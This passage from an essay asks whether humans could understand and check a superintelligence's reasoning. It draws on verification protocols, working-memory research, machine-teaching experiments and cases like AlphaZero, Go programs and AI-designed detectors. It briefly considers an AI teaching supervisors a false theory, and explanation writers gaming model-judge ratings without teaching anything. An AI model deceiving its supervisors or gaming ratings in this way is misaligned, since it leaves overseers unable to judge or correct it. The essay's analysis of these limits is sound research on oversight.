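Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, so they returned to a single prover. Other researchers had already shown that no single-prover method can work for all reasoning that depends on human judgement. For example, if changing any one of a million human answers would change the conclusion, the verifier has to check all million.

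Chen and colleagues showed that a single prover is enough when the reasoning is robust, meaning that the conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can change only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong. If that many are wrong, a verifier who checks 90 answers at random has about a 99% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the argument used a thousand answers or a million. The full protocol is more complicated because each question may depend on earlier answers, and the prover has to commit itself in advance so that it can't adjust its answers later.

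For reasoning that isn't robust, one proposal is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. That works well against careless mistakes, which differ from person to person, but not against mistakes that most people share. Ought's judges, for example, tended to believe whatever claim they saw. Even when the experts had made up a false claim, the judges' average verdict was usually that it was more likely true than not.

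## Laboratory measurements of how much a person can hold in mind

Factored cognition and debate both depend on cutting an argument into pieces small enough for one person to judge. Since the 1950s, psychologists have been measuring how large such a piece can be, and one of their experiments closely resembles calef's thought experiment.

### Moving balls

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical plus signs on a screen. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten began moving at random. Now and then a sign briefly turned into a solid square, and the student had to press a key if that sign was a target. The targets now looked like the other signs, so students could identify them only by following them. With five targets, the students responded correctly 85.6% of the time.

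The students were probably following several targets at once rather than jumping quickly from one to the next. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm set the speeds and distances so that someone jumping between targets would score at most about 40%, but the students scored 87%.

Later experiments kept finding a limit of about four objects. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, suspected that the number depended on how hard each object was to follow. They showed people 16 moving circles, with one to eight marked as targets, and let each person adjust the speed until they could just track all the targets for about five seconds. Every additional target lowered the top speed. Going from one target to two lowered it by 30%, and the trend suggested that people would reach their limit at about eight targets, when the circles were barely moving. At some higher speeds,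 people could follow one circle but not two.

calef's "five or perhaps six" is a reasonable figure for balls moving at a moderate speed, but no single number applies in all conditions. calef's remark that the balls tended to clump also fits the research, since people track targets more accurately when they picture them as the corners of one shape.

Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, recorded people's brain activity as tracking got harder. People followed four of eight discs for four seconds. The targets flickered at one rate and the other discs at another, so each set produced its own rhythm in electrical recordings from the scalp. A stronger rhythm for the targets indicated more attention to them. People found all four targets in 97% of trials at the slowest speed and 82% at the fastest, but the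 difference in rhythm strength between the targets and the other discs did not shrink. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that it does shrink when people track more targets. Adding targets therefore seems to spread attention more thinly, while speeding up the discs causes mistakes in some other way, perhaps because they pass close to each other more often. The recordings come only from successful trials, so they don't show how people divided their attention when tracking failed.

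Watching balls on a screen is easier than imagining them, because the screen shows where they are. The balls also move independently, so a person could learn the paths of a hundred by following them one at a time, as calef said. They are therefore a poor model of reasoning whose parts make sense only together.

### Items and chunks

The best-known figure for human memory is seven, from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People can usually repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. Miller wanted to know whether the limit was on the amount of information or the number of items.

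Miller measured information in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so a decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a word picked from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits in total. An experiment by Hayes found that they could repeat about five of the words and about nine binary digits (0s and 1s), which carry one bit each. If memory held a fixed amount of information, they should have been able to repeat only two or three words but 23 binary digits.

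Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a fixed number of chunks, almost regardless of how much each contains. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. Someone learning Morse code first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, and eventually whole words and phrases.

Miller also described an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits. The 18 digits

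101 000 100 111 001 110

become 5 0 4 7 1 6 if each group of three gets a name from 0 to 7. Smith drilled himself on this until it was almost automatic. He could remember 12 of the new digits, so he could repeat 36 binary digits after hearing them once, and with larger groups he reached about 40.

Miller suspected it was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" that the number seven turned up in several kinds of experiment. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, called seven a rough estimate and reviewed a wide range of experiments that pointed to a limit of three to five chunks. The estimate of seven arises because people who hear seven digits usually repeat them silently or join some of them together. When an experiment prevents both, they remember about four.

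These results support only half of calef's picture. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but there doesn't seem to be a fixed limit on how much each one contains. If a superintelligence thought in very large pieces, a person could still think with them after learning each one as a chunk. So it matters whether people could learn the chunks and how long that would take.

### Variables that interact

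Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested people's ability to work out how items affect each other, which repeating a list doesn't require. They used graphs in which the effect of one thing depends on another.

Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by 3 points for carrot cake but by only 1 point for chocolate. The preference for freshness depends on the flavour, so this is a two-way interaction, and a graph of it needs four bars. If flavour affects this preference more for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way and the graph needs eight bars. Each further variable doubles the number of bars.

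In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics and graduate students to choose the description that matched a bar graph of an interaction between variables. All the participants had experience with this kind of data. Larger interactions have more bars to read, so the researchers compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that also had eight bars in total. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four interacting variables.

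This is probably the best laboratory evidence for calef's position. The participants were experts, and they could read the figures from a graph instead of remembering them. They failed because they had to consider all the variables together. However, the study was small, the task was unusual, and a graph of 32 bars is an awkward way to present the data.

The participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, according to the University of Queensland (2005), so they seem to have noticed that they were struggling. But Halford warned that people at work may simplify a task in a way that leaves out some of what matters, especially under time pressure. He had told the University of Queensland (1998) that people often realise only afterwards that they were overloaded. A supervisor who simplified a superintelligence's plan in this way might mistakenly believe she had checked it.

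### What sets the limit

Psychologists still disagree about why the limit exists. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two main schools. One holds that working memory has about four slots that each store one item precisely, and that people lose whatever doesn't fit. The other holds that people can store any number of items, but that the items share a limited resource, so each becomes vaguer as more are added. A supervisor following a complicated plan would miss some parts altogether under the first view, but would have a vague idea of every part under the second. The results of the tracking experiments seem to fit the second view better, since even a second target slows people down.

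A different explanation is that people remember the items but lose track of how they are arranged. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on a word chosen at random from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. If the same is true of arguments, a person who has read one with eight claims might remember all eight but not which claims support which. That would be a serious problem, because an argument depends on those links.

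Other researchers think the limit comes from speed. They argue that memories fade unless people keep returning to them, so a person can hold only as many items as they can revisit before the first one fades. In *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019) wrote that this idea had gone over 40 years without a conclusive test, and set out to provide one. If the idea is correct, a faster brain would also hold more in mind, and it would make little sense to treat speed and capacity as separate advantages of a superintelligence.

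### What practice and paper add

Chess masters are the standard example of chunking. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies with more players found a small advantage for masters even then. In the real positions, the master saw familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one chunk.

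K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student known as S.F. raised the number of digits he could repeat from seven to 79 with about 230 hours of practice over 20 months. S.F. was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He then arranged these times into larger groups. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

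The chess master's and S.F.'s chunks contained more, but only in the subject each had practised, and neither seems to have become able to hold many more chunks at once. For reasoning, larger chunks can be nearly as good as more chunks. A master who recognises a castled king already knows how the king and the pieces around it work together, and doesn't have to work out their interactions again.

Larger chunks don't fully explain how S.F. remembered 79 digits, since he had far more than four running times to keep in order. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts learn to store information in long-term memory as they work, along with cues that let them retrieve it quickly. They called this long-term working memory. It would explain why people can stop partway through a text, do something else for half a minute and resume reading with little difficulty. This kind of memory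 increases how much information an expert can retrieve within a second or two, but not how much she can consider at once.

Practice can't produce skills like these without feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well but parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts handle varied cases and may never learn the answer. People could therefore expect to pick up a machine's way of thinking about problems that come in large numbers with known answers, but would find it much harder with one-off strategic plans, which a supervisor would most want to understand.

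Pencil and paper help in another way, by removing the need to consider many things together. Take the five-way interactions that defeated Halford's participants. The graph has 32 bars, which form 16 pairs of fresh and frozen cakes that are otherwise alike. Somebody with a pencil can do the following:

1. Subtract the frozen score from the fresh score in each pair, which leaves 16 differences.
2. Pair up these differences by flavour and subtract again, which leaves eight.
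3. Do the same for the other three variables in turn, which leaves four numbers, then two, then one.

If the last number isn't zero, there is a five-way interaction. Finding that number takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers, and a patient child could do them. So the limit that Halford and colleagues measured applies to what people can take in by looking. But the child could get the answer without understanding it, like the small child taught to do group theory.

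### A hundred interacting elements

A calculation can show how much difference it makes whether an argument splits into parts. Suppose that a machine's argument has 100 elements, that any four of them might interact, and that a person has to examine every group of four for ten seconds. The number of groups is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225

which would take her about 454 days without a break.

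Now suppose the same 100 elements form ten modules of ten, and the elements in one module affect the other modules only through a summary of what the module does. Each module contains 210 groups of four elements, so the ten modules contain 2,100. She can then treat each module as a single chunk and examine the 210 groups of four modules. That makes 2,310 groups in total, or 6.4 hours of work.

The two versions of the argument are equally long, but the interdependent one takes about 1,700 times as long to check. The gap widens as arguments grow. Checking 200 interdependent elements would take 20 years, while checking 20 modules of ten elements each would take 25 hours.

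These figures depend on generous assumptions. The person never tires or makes a mistake, ten seconds is always enough, and she can judge each group without looking at the others. In the modular case, somebody has also told her where the modules begin and end, and each module has a summary simple enough to learn as one chunk. Working out the modules for herself could easily take longer than the 6.4 hours.

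The interdependent case is also more manageable than it looks, because different people can take different groups. A team of 100 could finish in four and a half days. A computer could do it far faster if anyone could specify what to look for.

A team or a computer that examined only four elements at a time would not help with an argument that depended on five at once. Imagine a lamp with five switches that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. A person who knows the positions of any four switches has learned nothing about whether the lamp is on, because the fifth can always reverse the answer. That person could examine every group of four and wrongly conclude that the switches had no effect.

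Yet the lamp is easy to understand. Anyone who knows the rule can count the raised switches one at a time, and 40 switches are no harder than five. If the lamp followed no rule, a person would need a list of every combination. The list would have 32 lines for five switches and 1,048,576 for 20. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take 121 days for 20 switches and about 350,000 years for 40. Reasoning with many interdependent elements can therefore be easy to follow if it has a short rule, as string theory's equations do.

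### New thoughts or faster ones

Deutsch thinks extra memory makes no fundamental difference to what a mind can understand. If he is right, people with more working memory should be able to solve the same problems as everyone else, only faster.

People with more working memory tend to reason better. *Regulating Memory Use* lists working memory among the main predictors of reasoning, reading comprehension and complex decision making. In 2005, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway combined 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that either ability perfectly predicted the other. A review by Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle in the same year estimated the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at about 0.48.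 Working memory would account for about half of the differences between people in problem solving by the first estimate, and about a quarter of the differences in general intelligence by the second.

Speed seems to explain part of the link between working memory and reasoning. Adam Chuderski found in 2013 that the correlation was much stronger when people took a reasoning test under severe time pressure than when they had plenty of time. It didn't disappear when they had plenty of time, though, so the extra time did not let slower people with less working memory fully catch up.

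The correlation doesn't prove that a larger memory causes better reasoning. People who are good at ignoring distractions would do well on both kinds of test, and many psychologists now think working memory tests partly measure this control of attention. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly notes that adding memory chips to a computer would not by itself enlarge the working memory of a brain simulated on it.

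Training experiments haven't settled the matter, because people who practise memory tasks mostly get better only at those tasks. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed these experiments in 2016 and found no convincing evidence that the practice improved reasoning. Memory may matter less to reasoning than the correlation suggests, or the practice may not have increased the number of chunks people could hold, as it didn't for S.F.

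All this evidence also comes from comparing humans with each other. If most young adults hold between three and five chunks, we can learn very little from them about a mind that could hold a hundred.

The psychologist Gary Klein's work on expert judgement better illustrates how much one more element can matter. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Klein found that people usually work with about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. He suspected that working memory sets this limit. He asked experts how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism to a market economy. One professor traced how inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange would affect each other, and his forecast was fairly accurate. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and didn't work through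 what would happen. The professor also knew more about the subject, so the third cause may not fully explain the difference.

Even very good forecasters struggle to combine many causes. One participant in a forecasting tournament wrote down several reasons why Saudi Arabia might or might not agree to cut oil production in 2014, then concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%". He was right, but writing the reasons down only helped him remember them. He still had to weigh them by feel, because he had no method like the 31 subtractions.

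A machine with a much larger working memory could simulate thousands of causes interacting under explicit rules. It might find patterns that no human would think to look for. It could explain to us any that had a short summary. For the rest, a supervisor would know the rules but not what follows from them, like the string theorists with their theory.

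## Experiments that try to teach people what a machine has learned

If people can learn very large pieces of knowledge as single chunks, a machine that reasons in larger chunks than we do might be able to teach them to us. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching with learners from schoolchildren to chess grandmasters. The results are mixed, and in one experiment a correct explanation made people worse at the task.

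### The human window

In *Human Window on the World* (1985), the British AI pioneer Donald Michie describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in Toronto in 1977. The program was an early chess endgame database that listed the best moves for all four million positions with king and queen against king and rook.

The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters could normally do so against any human. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried repeatedly to beat the table and failed. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes Michie's account that the masters then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but could not get them from the program or from Thompson, because the table contained only moves.

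People could still learn from the table. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed against it at first. He then studied the endgame and won a second attempt, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed.

A program could also play this endgame by starting from the rules of chess and searching every continuation. A person can easily understand how such a program works, but she can't carry out the search in her head. With the table, she could look up each move but would have no idea why it was good. Other programs fall between these extremes and use rules such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board". Michie called the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out the *human window*.

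He thought this mattered well beyond chess. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens used a computer to control a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheets. The results were disappointing, so the company kept human operators to watch the computer and override it if something seemed wrong. But the operators couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

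This is a real case of people failing to supervise a machine they didn't understand. The machine was far from a superintelligence and only had to set the speeds of some rollers. Michie concluded that programmers who aim only for performance are likely to produce systems that experts can't supervise.

### Grading a machine by how well it teaches

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises three grades of machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A weak system makes more accurate predictions as it gets more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong system teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the same data alone.

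A system can be "weak" in this sense and still perform well, as Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. A program that beats everyone at Go is weak if it can't communicate anything it has learned.

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues devised a way to measure the highest grade. People study a machine's rules briefly, then use them from memory to classify new cases. Their average accuracy shows how comprehensible the rules are to people like them. The test doesn't rely on the feeling of understanding, because someone who found the rules satisfying but couldn't use them would do badly. Muggleton and colleagues reported the first ultra-strong result, on a simple classification task.

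### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a machine's explanations could also do harm. They compared people who learned from examples alone with people who also received explanations. They called an explanation beneficial if the second group scored higher on new cases and harmful if it scored lower.

They proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a *cognitive window*, a limit on the size of the machine's theory and on the mental effort needed to apply it.

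To set the limit on size, they assumed that a learner searches through possible theories for one that fits the examples. A theory is a set of logical rules, each with a conclusion and some conditions. If everyone in a group can grasp at most n rules, the number of theories they can search is

B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of templates for building a rule, p is the number of predicate symbols (names for concepts such as "legal move"), and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule.

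The formula counts the ways of filling in the templates. Suppose there are four templates, three predicate symbols and two conditions per rule. Each rule has three slots, one for its conclusion and two for its conditions, and any of the three symbols can go in each slot. This gives 4 × 3³ = 108 possible rules. People who can grasp two rules can therefore search 108², or 11,664, theories, while those who can grasp four can search 108⁴, or about 136 million.

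Ai and colleagues expect the explanation to be harmful if the machine chose its theory from a set larger than B, because people will learn only part of the theory and rely on that part. Nobody consciously goes through 136 million theories, so B is probably better understood as a measure of complexity than as a description of how people think.

A small theory can also be useless, if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols in everything a person has to consider. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. The effort of finding a legal move is then:

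1. The question "which board can I reach from this one?" costs 12, made up of 10 for the board, 1 for the concept of a move and 1 for the unknown answer.
2. The answer costs 21, because it contains the concept of a move and two complete boards.
3. Recognising that this is an answer costs 1.

The total is 34. A machine's theory helps only if its total is lower than that of a basic theory that uses only legal moves and wins. A new concept can lower the total by letting people skip part of the search.

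### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tried teaching noughts and crosses itself, to British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people they recruited online. They found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, moving the squares around so that people would be less likely to recognise it. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource.

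A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. It used the concept of a pair, which in noughts and crosses means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one, so the player wins with the other.

Winning in three moves is more complicated and takes seven rules to write out in full. You make exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block. The block must leave you without any pairs, but in a position where you can use the two-move rule.

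Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the original 15. During training, everyone found out which of two moves was correct, but only one group saw text and pictures explaining why.

Ninety people took part online. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The results differed by type of position:

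- For one-move wins, the explanations made no clear difference. It takes no less effort to apply the rule than to look for the winning territory.
- For two-move wins, people who saw explanations did better than people who didn't. If the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.
- For three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the scores of people who saw explanations fell. A fall this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

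People did worse after reading the explanations of three-move wins, even though the explanations were correct. This weakens the hope that truthful explanations would be enough for supervisors to understand a superintelligence.

Some participants also described their strategies in writing. Explanations helped with two-move wins, but only 2 of 37 answers from online participants who had seen the explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from those who hadn't. Nobody described the strategy for a three-move win well. People may have learned to recognise good moves without being able to say what made them good.

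The experiment is better evidence that explanations can be harmful than that the formula is correct. Ai and colleagues used the written answers to estimate that online participants could grasp two rules and students could grasp four. But these answers came from the same experiment that the estimates were supposed to explain, and only one theory exceeded the limits. The harm could start at five rules or at seven, or it could depend on something other than the number of rules. A second trial, with 13 students, was too small to help. The main analysis included only nine of them, and only two of those nine had learned without explanations.

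The participants also had only nine training positions, in a session designed to last no more than an hour. Many people have had more practice than that when learning to win at noughts and crosses. The result therefore shows that a brief explanation can be harmful, but we can infer little from it about the effect of months of teaching.

### Teaching in steps

One way to teach a theory that is too large to learn at once is to split it up. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, a fast way to put things in order. Their participants, who had no programming background, had to arrange fruit by weight using a balance that compared two pieces at a time.

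Merging means combining two rows that are already in order. You compare the lightest banana in each row, move the lighter of the two to a new row, and repeat. To sort eight bananas, you merge single bananas into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the fours into a row of eight. This takes at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 comparisons, whereas comparing every banana with every other takes 28.

Ai and colleagues found that people understood sorting better if they learned to merge first. Some rediscovered the strategy of splitting the problem into smaller ones and combining the results. People who also saw the machine's explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

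They suggest that teaching in steps works because it leaves people with fewer theories to search, and the formula for B shows how large this effect could be. With the figures used earlier, learning four rules together means searching about 136 million theories. Suppose instead that a person first learns two rules that define a new concept, such as merging. That means searching 11,664 theories. The new concept then counts as a fourth predicate symbol, so learning the other two rules means searching

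4² × 4⁶ = 65,536

theories. The two stages add up to 77,200, less than a thousandth of the original number.

This is good evidence that people can learn more from a machine when it presents its ideas in the right order. But merge sort splits naturally into merging and sorting, and a person can learn to merge without knowing what it is for. A theory whose parts only make sense together can't easily be taught one part at a time. The researchers also already understood merge sort, so they could choose a sensible order. If no human understood the theory, the machine would have to choose the lessons and their order.

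### Explanations written by language models

In both studies, the researchers wrote templates by hand to turn the machine's rules into explanations, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the explanations instead.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test rules out about half of the remaining possibilities whatever its result. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides only about 0.54 bits on average.

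A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Some language models translated the rules into plain English, others summarised the translations, and a third group scored the results. Human experts then checked the highest-scoring explanations for errors and chose which to use.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144 of them. Forty learned without explanations, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which call for the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three types of question.

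The language models acting as judges had scored the model-written explanations higher than the handwritten templates from the earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn in at least some cases. The judges seem to have rewarded length, detail and structure, which don't necessarily make an explanation easier to use. If developers trained a machine to write explanations that get high ratings, it could learn to write ones that score well but teach people nothing.

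Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, the short expert explanations led to clearly better results on circuits than either the model-written explanations or no explanation. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the researchers compared many subgroups, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.

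The experts' explanations didn't help the full group either, so the main result shouldn't be attributed to the use of language models. The models were DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much less capable than today's, and they gave everyone the same text. The experiment didn't test whether a language model could teach people as a good tutor does, by asking questions, noticing what a student has misunderstood and trying again.

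### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The experiments described so far taught strategies that people already knew. In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to find ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for combinations of these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it considered but rejected. They treated each combination as a possible concept. It had no name, and the researchers didn't need to know what it meant.

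They then used two filters:

- To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
- To check whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players. They kept concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's.

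Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied positions that illustrated the same concepts, along with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is encouraging for Friedenbach. The grandmasters were among the world's best human players, and they seem to have learned something from a machine that no person had taught, without any explanation in words. Perhaps experts can pick up a new concept from well-chosen examples, much as they learned to recognise a castled king, whereas Michie expected that a machine would have to state its knowledge in symbols before it could teach.

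But the study had no control group. Any strong player might improve after an hour or two of difficult puzzles, whether or not the puzzles illustrated AlphaZero's concepts, and the later positions might have suited the players better. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally hard positions without the concepts would have made the result much more convincing, though few players are strong enough to recruit.

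The scoring also measures only whether the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move. They could learn to choose that move in certain kinds of position without being able to explain its purpose.

### From games to a superintelligence

Schut and colleagues showed that people could probably learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not how much. They removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, and those may include the ones people would find hardest. To find out how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond human players, someone would have to try teaching the discarded concepts too. Go players also changed how they played after AlphaGo, but that doesn't show how much of AlphaGo's play is beyond them.

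The grandmasters also had the advantage of already knowing the machine's subject. They had studied chess for most of their lives, so they could connect a new concept to thousands of familiar ones. A superintelligence might work in fields that no human has studied. Its supervisors could then be more like the Island Game players, who were new to the game.

In all these experiments, the researchers could also be fairly sure that what they were teaching was right. People can check every position in noughts and crosses, and AlphaZero's wins had shown that it played well. If a superintelligence taught its supervisors a false theory, they might get better at predicting its answers without getting better at judging whether those answers were true.

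Most of these experiments also didn't measure whether people could notice a machine's mistakes, which is what supervisors need to do. The Hoogovens operators had to do this, but they didn't have to roll steel better than the computer. Baskar and colleagues come closer to measuring this skill by counting an explanation as intelligible if a person can refute it. In one of their examples, a program concluded from a chest X-ray that the patient did not have Covid, partly because the lungs were unlikely to contain cloudy patches. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation had left out a cloudy patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid.

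The explanation taught the radiologist nothing about reading X-rays, but she understood it, and she could see what was wrong with it because she could look at the X-ray herself. In chess, researchers could test the same ability to spot errors by secretly replacing some of AlphaZero's moves with bad ones and checking whether grandmasters who had studied its concepts were better at finding the replacements.

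## Machine results that people tried to understand afterwards: games, designs and proofs

In the teaching experiments, researchers chose what people would learn and prepared the lessons. Usually nobody does this, so when a machine produces a winning line of play, a design or a proof, specialists have to work out for themselves why it is right. They have been doing this since the 1970s, and the time they needed is some of the most direct evidence on calef's claim that understanding would come too slowly.

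### Chess endgames

The table that defeated two chess masters in 1977 covered only four pieces. In the 1980s, Thompson computed five-piece endgames, including two bishops against a knight. Players had generally believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take up to 66 moves.

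Michie and John Roycroft, an English authority on endgames, wanted to know whether an expert could learn this endgame from the table. Roycroft studied it at length and tested himself against it. He learned a good deal about how the win proceeds but did not fully master the endgame, and he and Michie did not find a set of principles that a player could memorise and rely on.

Tables with more pieces contain much longer wins. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to make a winning capture. A later seven-piece table contains a forced mate in 549. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endgames than someone who had learned chess the day before.

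Other tables have been more helpful. The grandmaster John Nunn spent years working with Thompson's tables in the early 1990s and wrote books of advice based on them, including one on rook endings. Many rook endings depend on a few ideas, such as cutting off the enemy king, and Nunn could use the table to find out where each idea works.

Nunn's books show that an endgame table can contain principles that nobody has yet extracted, so Roycroft's difficulties don't prove that his endgame has none. But if a win of several hundred moves had a short explanation, strong players would probably recognise some purpose in at least part of it, and they mostly don't.

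### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have learned much more from machines. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, and within about two years anyone could download a program of similar strength. Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect on human play in a 2023 PNAS study.

The study used 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gives a 52% chance and the human's gives 49%, the human's move is three percentage points worse. The comparison required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns.

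Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier ones had been. In an essay on the research, the writer Henrik Karlsson attributed about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the rest to moves that differed from the program's choice. This suggests that players learned something more general than a list of moves.

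Go teachers used to discourage players from invading a corner early, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the centre. Go programs invade early all the time, and professionals have learned from them to do the same. Professionals explain that the wall is worth less than they had thought. People found this short explanation within a few years.

The study measures the quality of moves, so it can't show how much of the programs' reasoning the players understand. Professionals still lose to the programs.

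People have also learned of a weakness that the programs' designers had missed. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for ways to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo often fails to detect that a ring-shaped group of its stones is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, studied the program's method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. So a person can learn something important about a machine that plays far better than any human, although in this case another machine had to discover it first.

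### Detectors and chips

A gravitational-wave detector sends laser light along two arms several kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, and the detector measures the change by recombining the light from the two arms. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to search among a very large number of possible arrangements of mirrors, lasers and other components. The program adjusted the arrangements to make the detector more sensitive, and the results were published in Physical Review X in 2025.

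In simulations, the best designs could observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times as large as the best human design for the same purpose could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could see up to about 3.7 times as far. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were an incomprehensible mess. His team removed the clutter, then needed months to work out how one of the designs worked. That design had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

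Once the physicists had cleaned up the design, they could explain it with ideas already in the literature. This supports Friedenbach, and a delay of months hardly matters for a detector that would take years to build. But they published 50 designs and explained only some of them this way, and those may have been the easiest to explain.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used AI to design the metal structures that guide signals in wireless chips. Engineers usually assemble these from standard shapes whose behaviour they can calculate one at a time. The group instead trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of small metal patches would affect a signal, then searched for patterns with the desired effect. They published the method in Nature Communications in December 2024. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said humans cannot really understand them, but that they can work better.

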